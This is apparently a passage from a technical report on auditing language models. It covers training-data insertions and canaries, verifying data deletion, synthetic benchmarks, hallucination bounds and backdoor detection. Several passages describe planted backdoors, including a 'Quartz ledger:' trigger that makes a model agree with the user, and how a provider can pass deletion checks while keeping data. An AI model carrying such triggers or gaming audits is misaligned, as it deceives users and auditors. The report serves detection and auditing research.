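Developers might worry that insertions will damage a model, or that insertions for different purposes will interfere with each other. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) put ten experiments into one training run of a small OLMo 2 model, changing 1.8 percent of the run's 210 billion tokens. Some experiments inserted benchmark questions, some inserted canaries, and one planted backdoors. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched, the model scored 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for the original model at the same point in training.

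Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. For example, inserting four copies of benchmark questions raised accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and inserting 144 copies raised it by 19.

Bordt and Pawelczyk check for interference between experiments in advance by briefly continuing the training of a partly trained model on text that includes about 1 percent data from one experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeat the process for each experiment. When they applied this method to ordinary benchmarks, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between their own experiments, although the method was unsuitable for one of the ten. A short trial could also miss effects that build up over a full training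 run.

### Canaries in the Apertus models

Apertus is a family of open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data between 1 and 128 times to test whether the models would reproduce them (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

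They hoped to prevent this with Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a complete passage. Whether a token is left out depends on a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before it, so exact copies of a passage always have the same gaps.

The developers gave each model the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. The protection worked as measured by overlap, scored from 0 to 1. The larger model scored 0.178 for passages left out of training and 0.188 for passages inserted 128 times.

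However, 22 of the 10,672 passages had an overlap of at least 0.7. All came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear in many places on the web. Web copies often break lines differently, and one changed token is enough to move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words missing from another. An audit that used only obscure passages would have missed this problem, because nobody else publishes slightly different versions of them.

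Hernández-Cano and colleagues also inserted random strings, invented personal details and a few harmless poisoned examples. In one set, 50 conversations, each included twice, pair a nonsense string with replies in German. The developers published these insertions, so outside researchers can test whether the string still triggers German replies after later training.

### Marking data before asking for its deletion

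Customers who ask the shop to delete their data might want to know whether it still affects the model. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but as Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check*, it does not specify how to test a trained model for what remains of the deleted data.

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, proposed that people mark their data before handing it over. Suppose a company trains a model to sort news articles into four categories, using articles that its customers supply. A customer picks four random words as a private trigger, puts them near the end of half their articles, and labels all of those articles with one randomly chosen category. If the model trains on these articles, it learns to give that category whenever the four words appear. The customer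 then asks the company to delete their data and sends the new model n fresh articles containing the trigger.

Let q be the chance that the model gives the chosen category if the company has deleted the data, and p the chance if it has not. The customer accuses the company if more than k of the n answers match the chosen category. If the answers are independent, the chance of a false accusation is

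Σⱼ₌ₖ₊₁ⁿ C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The chance of missing a failure to delete is

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

In the news experiment, p was 95.6 percent and q was 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four categories. With 30 articles and k = 16, the chance of a false accusation is about 0.05 percent, and the chance of missing undeleted data is less than one in 100 billion.

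Customers can estimate p by testing the trigger shortly before they request deletion, and q by testing a trigger the model has never trained on. The Hubble models show that later training can erase the effects of earlier examples, so a customer who relied on an old estimate of p might mistake ordinary forgetting for deletion.

Sommer and colleagues also tested the method on four image datasets, with 5 percent of users marking half of their data. The marks barely affected the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs. They then had the provider try to remove backdoors without deleting any data. On the image datasets, this lowered p to between 67 and 85 percent, but with 30 queries the chance of missing undeleted data was still below one in 20,000. They could not run this defence on the text model.

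These were small classifiers, and the researchers simulated deletion by leaving users out of the training data from the start. The test also assumes that the provider can't tell who is asking. A provider that could tell could give each customer a model trained without that customer's data and keep using the old model for everyone else. The shop's customers also write only their own messages, while staff write the replies, so a customer can't easily teach the model to respond to a trigger in a particular way.

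### Passing the test without forgetting

The test checks only for the mark, so a provider might remove the trigger's effect and leave whatever else the model may have learned from someone's data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a provider can pass checks based on planted marks while keeping the information it was supposed to delete.

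A simpler way to hide information is to filter the model's answers or instruct the model not to discuss it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neither changes the weights, so removing the filter or instruction brings the information back. An auditor with only a chat account can't remove either. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) considers checks of a model's answers the weakest assurance of deletion, because traces can remain in its internal representations.

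*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) describes a way for providers to show people evidence of deletion. The provider must keep the original model, because the method compares how probable an answer is under that model and under one altered to forget the requested data. If necessary, the altered model is trained further to widen this difference for the requested data while keeping it near zero for other data. The provider can then show that the two kinds of data are clearly separate.

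But the original model still drafts the answers that users receive. If it assigns a draft a much higher probability than the altered model does, the system discards the draft and generates another without the words that caused the rejection. This may keep the information out of the answers, but the weights that contain it remain in use. I think the provider's evidence shows only that the filter can detect the data, not that the data is gone.

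### Checking the test against a retrained model

Researchers often use ordinary membership tests instead of planted marks. If a test can no longer distinguish deleted documents from documents the model never trained on, they take this as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder checked this reasoning by fine-tuning small language models on 1,000 documents, then retraining them from the same starting point without 200 of the documents. The retrained models are examples of successful deletion, so a sound test should give them an AUC of about 0.5.

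For a collection of books and the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC was 0.257. The test distinguished the "deleted" books from the comparison books even though the fine-tuning had used neither. The likely reason is that the original model had already trained on books like the deleted ones but not on the comparison books. When the researchers switched to comparison books from the same group as the deleted ones, the AUC rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the first result and tried it in only one setting.

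The test gave a sensible result for retrained models in another setting, with scientific papers and a model called Llama-3.2-1B. Gulati and Wunder used it there to judge three methods that try to remove data without full retraining. To pass, a method had to meet several conditions:

- The membership test's AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the deleted papers had to rise at least half as much as retraining raised it, while the loss on the remaining papers changed by no more than a fifth of that amount.
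- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, could rise by at most 10 percent on the remaining papers and on other test papers.

No version of the three methods passed. Some models would have passed if the membership test had been the only requirement, but they had become much worse at predicting the papers they were supposed to keep. Damage to the whole model can remove the signs of membership without selective forgetting.

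Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with Hubble. They tried to make the largest perturbed model forget half of the book passages and biographies it had trained on 256 times, while keeping the other half. They compared the results with the standard model, which had trained on none of these texts. None of the three methods matched the standard model on the half to forget without also harming performance on the half to keep.

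Gulati and Wunder recommend retraining for a few representative requests to check that a test works, then using the test on deletion methods that take less computation. The shop could do this for its own 50,000 conversations, but not for the general-purpose model's earlier training, because it does not have that data.

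## What do tasks with a known generator reveal about a model?

Retraining a model without the deleted data gives an auditor a correct result to compare other deletion methods with. Synthetic data can provide such a reference for many other questions. An auditor who has the program that generated the data can compute the right answers, and often the best score any model could get.

Suppose a program writes a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step it switches to the other symbol with probability 0.1 and otherwise repeats the last one. A model predicts each symbol from the earlier ones, and its loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. The best possible model gives a switch a probability of exactly 0.1. It loses 3.322 bits on each switch and 0.152 bits on each repeat, so its average loss is

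0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits per symbol.

This is the entropy rate of the sequence. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula for a Markov chain, which is a process whose next symbol depends only on the current one:

H = −Σᵢⱼ μᵢ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ,

where μᵢ is the long-run share of symbols that are i, and aᵢⱼ is the probability that j follows i.

If the true chance of a switch is 0.1, a model that puts it at 0.2 has an average loss of 0.522 bits. Of that, 0.053 bits come from the model's own error, and the rest comes from randomness that no model could predict. A test sequence may happen to contain few switches, which would lower any good model's loss, so the auditor should score the ideal predictor on the same sequence and compare the two losses.

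This measurement can miss rare faults. Suppose the model predicts correctly except after twenty switches in a row, when it gives the next symbol a probability of one in a million. The program produces twenty switches in a row at about one position in 10²⁰. The fault adds about 20 bits of loss each time it occurs, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits per symbol on average. A test on a trillion symbols has about a one in 100 million chance of containing the pattern. The training data almost certainly didn't contain it either, so training offered no opportunity to correct the fault.

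But an auditor who knows the generator can write the pattern out by hand. The correct probability of another switch is still 0.1, so the auditor sees the fault immediately. There are only about a million possible patterns of twenty switches and repeats, so the auditor could test them all. There are about 10³⁰ patterns of 100 steps, which is too many to test, so the auditor again has to guess where to look.

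### Sequences with a known best predictor

A network can learn one fixed process by memorizing a few probabilities. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) gave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a harder task by drawing new parameters for every training sequence. The networks could therefore learn only what the sequences had in common. The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayesian one that uses the family of processes and the probability of each set of parameters. It starts each sequence without the sequence's parameters and updates its estimate of them after every symbol.

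The simplest sequences were coin tosses. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins that landed heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, and another on coins with any bias. They then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 tosses, the total loss was 2.293 bits lower for the network with the narrower training. The difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

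In a harder task, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. Each sequence used a different, secret assignment of symbols to pairs. The table gives the extra loss per symbol after 1,024 symbols, compared with a predictor that knows all the parameters.

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
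| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Best possible predictor | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that treats the symbols as unrelated, which suggests that they mostly failed to learn the pairs. Without the reference scores, an auditor would see only that one network was better than another.

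Feder and Urbanke also predicted how networks would fail on sequences unlike their training data. They took a network trained on 64 symbols with a fixed assignment to pairs and shuffled the symbols in the test. Using only the training process, without the weights or any earlier queries to the network, they calculated that in one setting the extra loss would level off at 2.237 bits as the sequence grew. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the network and 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor on the same sequences.

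A close match in loss doesn't prove that the network computes its predictions in the same way as the Bayesian predictor. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to check this. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that, in transformers trained on a process with three hidden states, the final layer's activations contained estimates of the current state much like those of a Bayesian predictor. An auditor with only query access could not have observed this.

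### Invented people

A language model can answer a question about a real person from memory, or infer a likely answer from the person's name, country or job. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) separates memory from inference by training models on biographies of people who do not exist. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and no attribute can be worked out from the others. A program puts these facts into sentences using a pool of templates. For each person, the researchers tested the model on templates held out of training, so it couldn't succeed by reproducing a sentence it had seen.

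The researchers compared the models with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. The baseline is easy to compute. For example, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar dataset of 10,000 people, each randomly assigned one of 100 jobs. A model that knows nothing about individuals can name the right job 1 percent of the time, and its loss is at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If a model's loss is 3 bits, it has learned roughly 3.6 bits about the average person's job.

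The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained, which had 44 million weights by default, quickly reached the baseline and then stayed there for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. The models began to learn about individuals only after this plateau, and at the same time they began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those they had trained on, but more confident than they should have been. An auditor can test for this with queries alone, because a model has no basis for a confident answer about somebody the auditor has just made up.

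Further training on new people also damaged what the models had learned about the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented the loss. The shop's fine-tuning could similarly damage what the general-purpose model already knew.

Invented facts also show that a model may be unable to use a fact in its training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it that "B is A", and finds that models become able to recognize a fact and to recall it at different points in training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews research in which models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if the earlier training had presented facts in several wordings. So an auditor who finds a fact in the training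 set still has to ask the model about it.

### A lower bound on invented facts

Confident falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that certain models must produce them at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

Suppose each of the shop's 50,000 conversations states one fact about a product, such as the length of its guarantee, and 15,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other conversation. The Good–Turing estimate then implies that about 15,000/50,000, or 30 percent, of new conversations would state a fact that isn't in the training set. A large share of one-off facts in a sample suggests that the sample has missed many others.

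A model is calibrated here if the statements it produces with a given probability also have that probability, on average, in the source of the training data. Roughly 30 percent or more of a calibrated model's statements must concern facts that were not in its training data. Far more unseen statements are false than true, and the model can't distinguish between them, so almost all of the unseen statements it produces will be false.

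Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and C is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the number of true statements, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. If C is 0.05 and there are 100,000 plausible false statements for every true one, the shop's model must hallucinate in at least about 22 percent of the statements it produces without a prompt (0.30 − 0.05 − 0.003 − 0.031).

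The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution.
- The training data contains no false statements.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and each is expected to be equally common in the source.

The last assumption excludes anything that follows a rule, such as arithmetic. It would also fail for the shop if the general-purpose model had already been trained on other text about the products, or if most kettles had the same guarantee. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker version in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average one. This multiplies the term 300F/H by r, so in the example r = 100 would raise it from 0.003 to 0.3 and make the bound useless.

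The theorem also does not explain why a model would hallucinate about facts that appear many times. Academic references usually appear in several places, so invented references need another explanation, possibly limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), small transformers with about one weight per fact gave some false statements the same high confidence as true ones.

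Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If S is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and each question has at least E possible wrong answers, then with 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration. Their example is birthdays, with S = 20 percent and E = 364. For a billion training examples, the bound is about 19 percent minus δ. For a million, it is only about 8 percent minus δ, so the simple rule that the error rate is at least S needs a lot of data. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of little more than S, which means that nobody can prove a much higher bound in this setting.

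An auditor can estimate δ without the weights if the interface returns probabilities. They calculate the share of training examples to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E, calculate the same share for answers the model generates, and take the difference.

The data alone therefore sets a minimum only for the sum of the hallucination rate and the miscalibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. Models tend to be well calibrated after their first stage of training, but developers then train them further, partly to reduce falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors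 because it often declined to answer, though its accuracy was slightly lower. An auditor can't predict such a difference by counting facts in the training data.

### Experiments with facts that appear once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality exactly, and the size of the effect varied a lot between models and datasets.

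They then fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on invented biographies. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. They also made some models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucinations by about 40 percent, which is consistent with the theorem. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly constant, while the accuracy of a normally trained model kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent.

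In November 2026, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues fine-tuned two larger and newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas with given properties (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). They used training sets in which 0 to 100 percent of the examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the same database, a larger share of these examples led to more false proposals, but also to more correct formulas that the model had never seen.

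The original theorem allows almost no such discoveries because it treats all unseen statements alike. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among these statements, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each plausible statement has a 20 percent chance of being true, the model produces, on average, one discovery for every four falsehoods.

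The number of correct formulas also rose with the once-seen share when the researchers kept the number of element combinations fixed, so greater variety alone does not explain the result. The number stopped rising when they trained for three or five passes over the second-stage data, which made calibration worse in training sets with many once-seen combinations. This fits the theory but does not directly test the original bound, because the theorem counts individual facts and the researchers counted combinations of elements, each of which can include many materials.

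### Test suites with adjustable difficulty

A generator can also produce tests for a model that somebody else trained, and the exact questions are very unlikely to have been in that model's training data. *ArgGYM* (2026), a set of reasoning tasks about conflicting arguments, keeps a generated problem only if a separate program confirms that it contains the intended kind of reasoning. It also records the random seeds so that other people can recreate the test.

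The main advantage for an auditor is control over what changes. The shop's auditor could write a program that produces refund requests for orders of one to five items, then raise the number to 50 without changing the policy or wording. If the model's accuracy falls at 12 items, the number of items is the likely cause. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses tasks that people find easy but tedious, and increases such parameters until the models fail. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well handle larger values. The study used 20 problems for most settings, so even a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate of 10 percent.

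Many suites change several things at once as they raise the difficulty. *Reasoning Core* (2026) has a single difficulty setting that can affect the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. *Agentick* (2026), a set of 37 tasks in which an AI system must take a series of actions, enlarges its grids, adds obstacles and tightens time limits. GPT-5 mini's average success on these tasks fell from 49 percent on the easy level to 19 percent on the expert level, but an auditor can't tell from this drop which of the changes caused the failures.

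Difficulty labels need checking too. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) tested eight reasoning models at six difficulty levels and found an average correlation of −0.96 between level and accuracy, so its labels ranked the problems well. But *ArgGYM* warns that a higher level does not guarantee a harder problem.

These suites can show where a model starts to fail, but they can't show whether that point lies outside the range of its training data, which outsiders rarely know. To study that question, researchers have to control the training as well. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trains transformers to track a hidden state over 20 steps, then varies the length of the test sequences. A network that has learned a general updating rule should keep working beyond 20 steps, while one that has memorized a 20-step calculation should fail.

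### Small models and clean data

Most of the models trained from scratch in these experiments are tiny compared with those that companies deploy. The largest transformers in Feder and Urbanke's study have 26 million weights. The training data is also much tidier than real text, which contains mistakes, contradictions and facts that imply each other. Feder and Urbanke expect their predictions to fail for language models whose training data is not freshly drawn from a stable family of sources.

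Such experiments are useful because real text provides no comparable ground truth. If the shop's model has a loss of 2 bits per word on customer messages, nobody knows whether a better model could reach 1.5. Small models can also resemble large ones in relevant ways. Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier evidence that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts much as large language models do. The link between items seen once in training and false statements has appeared both in bigram models and in a model with 20 billion weights.

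An effect may keep its direction but not its size from one model to another, and sometimes even the direction changes. Repeating examples late in training reduced hallucinations in one family of models and increased them in another, although both were trained on the same kind of invented biographies. An auditor therefore shouldn't apply a number measured on a small model to a deployed one.

The objection is weaker when only the test is synthetic. An auditor can put a sequence from a known process into an existing model's prompt and compare the model's predictions with the best possible ones. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) does this with ordinary language models, using processes whose state is hidden. The best score for these processes has no exact formula, but it does have upper and lower bounds. The shop's auditor could likewise send the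 deployed model thousands of generated refund requests, and every wrong decision would be a fault in the deployed model itself. A high pass rate would be less informative, because it would cover only the kinds of message the program can write, and real customers misspell product names, change their minds and ask about two orders at once.

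## How well can auditors find a backdoor that someone else planted?

A program that writes refund requests is very unlikely to produce a trigger phrase that somebody planted in the shop's training data. Researchers have built many detectors for such backdoors, which much of the literature calls "trojans". They test these detectors in contests because nobody has a list of the real models that contain backdoors. The organisers train many models, some with a backdoor and some without, using a documented procedure. Entrants receive some of the models, are told which have backdoors, and build a detector, which the organisers score on models the entrants have never seen.

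### TrojAI

The largest of these contests was TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deployed a model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The first models classified traffic signs, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign that made the model mistake one type of sign for another. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

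Entrants got a training set of labelled models. They submitted their detector as a software package, which ran on a government machine without a network connection, and they could try again about every 12 hours. The organisers withheld the test models, partly because a person who could examine them by hand might solve the problem without an automatic detector. Most rounds also had a third set of models, which the organisers used to check whether entrants had learned about the test set from repeated attempts.

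The TrojAI detectors had access to all of a suspect model's weights but not to its training data. This report studies the reverse case, so most TrojAI results show what an auditor could do with more access to the model. Many of the best results came from trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that makes the model misbehave. These are its highest AUCs in some of the rounds.

| Round | Test models | AUC |
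| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row comes from only 12 models. The contests also make detection look more useful than it would be in practice, because half of the models in them have backdoors. If backdoors were rare, a detector with these scores would flag more clean models than backdoored ones, as with the poisoned conversations in the shop's training set.

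The rounds ended in 2024, and the largest models had 9 billion weights, so these scores are out of date. Reese and colleagues think the older methods would need too much computation to work on today's largest language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search.

### Other competitions

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022, had five tracks. In one, entrants had to identify which networks had trojans, in another which answer the trojan produced, and in a third what the trigger looked like. For the third, the organisers compared each entry with the true triggers, which they had kept secret (CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2022).

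Finding the trigger was much harder in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a recall of about 0.16 for the search methods in a language-model version of the challenge. The challenge's organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

In a 2024 competition, entrants had to reconstruct backdoor triggers in a form that a person could recognize. They received one image classifier with 16 backdoors, 12 of which they knew about. The organizers showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right description from eight. Reese and colleagues report on an entry from TrojAI's evaluators, which had the second-highest average. In that entry, 92 percent of people correctly identified a clownfish trigger, but only 5 percent identified a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

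*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (2026) describes an easier game, in which one team trains two similar models and the other tries to identify the one with the hidden behaviour. With hints, methods based on adversarial attacks picked the right image classifier every time. For language models, the methods that worked needed some hints about the inputs that triggered the bad behaviour. An auditor of a real model has no such hints and no similar model without the behaviour to compare it with.

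### A detector that needs only queries and clean data

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) introduced *CBD*, which they call the first certified backdoor detector. It works on image classifiers, and the auditor needs only the model's answers, a small set of clean images and the model's architecture.

The method relies on triggers being robust. A useful trigger still works if the picture is slightly blurred or noisy, so pictures close to a triggered one also get the attacker's chosen answer. If the trigger is a small change, some of those pictures are close to ordinary ones too. Random noise added to ordinary pictures should then produce the attacker's answer unusually often, and the auditor tests for this.

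1. Pick one image from each of the K classes, making sure that the model classifies it as that class.
2. Add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each image 1,024 times, and record how often the model gives each answer.
3. Average these frequencies over the K images. The highest average is the score s.
4. Train N clean models with the same architecture on the clean images, and calculate s for each.
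5. Discard the m highest of the N scores as outliers, and raise an alarm if the suspect model's score is higher than nearly all the rest.

Suppose there are four classes. If noise rarely changes a clean model's answers, each class gets about a quarter of them and s is about 0.25. If a backdoor's target is class 4 and noise moves images from the other three classes there 40 percent of the time, class 4 gets (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 55 percent of the answers. With 100 comparison models, no discarded outliers and a significance level of 5 percent, the test flags the suspect if its score is higher than at least 95 of theirs.

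The certificate describes which backdoors cannot escape. Let s* be the comparison score that the suspect has to exceed. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K images, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of pixel values. Let π be the probability that the trigger still works after the noise, for the image where it works least well. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

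Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*)].

The proof uses the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of the triggered image. If the model gives the attacker's answer on noisy copies of the triggered image with probability π, it must give that answer on noisy copies of the original with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it. The condition ensures that this lower bound exceeds s*. For example, with σ = 1, s* = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the detector catches every trigger with Δ below 1.9. If the trigger works under noise only 70 percent of the time (π = 0.7), the limit drops to about 0.78.

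The auditor doesn't know Δ or π, so they can't tell in advance whether a particular backdoor meets the condition. But if there is no alarm, they can rule out every backdoor that meets it and has a single trigger and a single target class. This is consistent with the earlier results on undetectable backdoors, because those triggers need not affect the answers to noisy versions of ordinary inputs.

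The false positive rate depends on which comparison models the auditor happens to train, so its guarantee is a probabilistic one. Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down, where α is the significance level. The false positive rate is then no larger, in distribution, than a random variable with the distribution Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), whose average is

(m + l + 1)/(N + 1).

With N = 100 and α = 5 percent, this average is 5.9 percent if the auditor discards no outliers and 24.8 percent if they discard 20. Discarding outliers lowers the threshold, which helps the detector catch more backdoors but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the comparison models tend to score higher than real clean models. This was true in the experiments, probably because the comparison models had much less training data.

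Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on 50 backdoors per dataset, each with a small random pattern as its trigger. The table shows their best results over several noise levels and numbers of outliers.

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
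| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee covers far fewer of the triggers other researchers commonly use, because these change the image more. For a small square on traffic signs, the detector caught 90 percent of the backdoors, but its guarantee covered only 15 percent. On CIFAR-10, with 20 outliers discarded, it caught 75 percent of such backdoors and wrongly flagged 25 percent of clean models. It can't detect triggers that slightly warp the whole picture, although adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote largely disabled them.

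The shop's auditor could not use this detector on the chat model. Text has no direct equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel, the model's replies don't fall into a few classes, and the auditor would have to train dozens of language models for comparison.

### Detectors that learn from many models

Another approach treats detection as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does this without running the suspect model or knowing anything about the trigger. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a set of comparable models labeled as clean or backdoored.

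If all the models started from the same public model, the auditor subtracts the public model's weights from each model's weights, leaving only what later training changed. The auditor then rescales the differences, chooses which of the network's weight arrays to use, and fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each remaining number by a coefficient and adds up the products. The sum for a new model is converted into the probability that it has a backdoor.

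When models are trained from random starting weights, their internal units have no fixed order, so the tenth unit of one network doesn't correspond to the tenth unit of another. The auditor therefore sorts the numbers within each array before comparing them. Reese and colleagues report that on networks from the 2022 challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On TrojAI models that shared a public starting point, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUC for one architecture fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

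Without sorting, the method reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99 in three TrojAI rounds from 2022 and 2023, on object detection, image classification and question answering. In another object-detection round it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the best competing detector scored 0.93. Detection can also get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites later work in which the AUC of a weight classifier for language models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

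### Detectors that examine a single model's weights

An auditor with the weights can also examine one model on its own. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes an early example of trigger inversion. For every pair of classes, the detector uses the model's gradients to search for the smallest change that makes the model classify most clean images of the first class as the second. In a clean model, every pair should need a fairly large change. If one pair needs a much smaller change than the others, the detector reports a backdoor and gives that change as an estimate of the trigger.

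*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, January 2026) proposes fitting a small add-on to an image classifier for each class in turn, with the original weights frozen. If the model has already learned a shortcut to a class, the add-on should need only a small adjustment in a direction that the existing weights support. The method does this once with clean images and once with images generated from the model itself, then checks whether both runs point to the same class. A later revision reports tests on 89 backdoored models. The two runs agreed on 62 models and were right about 61 of them. For the other 27, the method gave a shortlist of about two classes, which included the right one 17 times. Because every model tested had a backdoor, these figures measure how well the method identifies the target class, which is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

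Khilar's detector, from November, looks for the trigger for a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model without running that model. The auditor needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's, to find what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on the original model's representation of that token.
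3. Do the same for the clean versions, and express each of the suspect's measurements as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
4. Leave out punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

The third step corrects for fine-tuning's tendency to amplify the same tokens whatever the model is being taught. Before this correction, the rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. In one test, a model correctly answered questions about capital cities unless the question began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever the user suggested. The detector ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, so the auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

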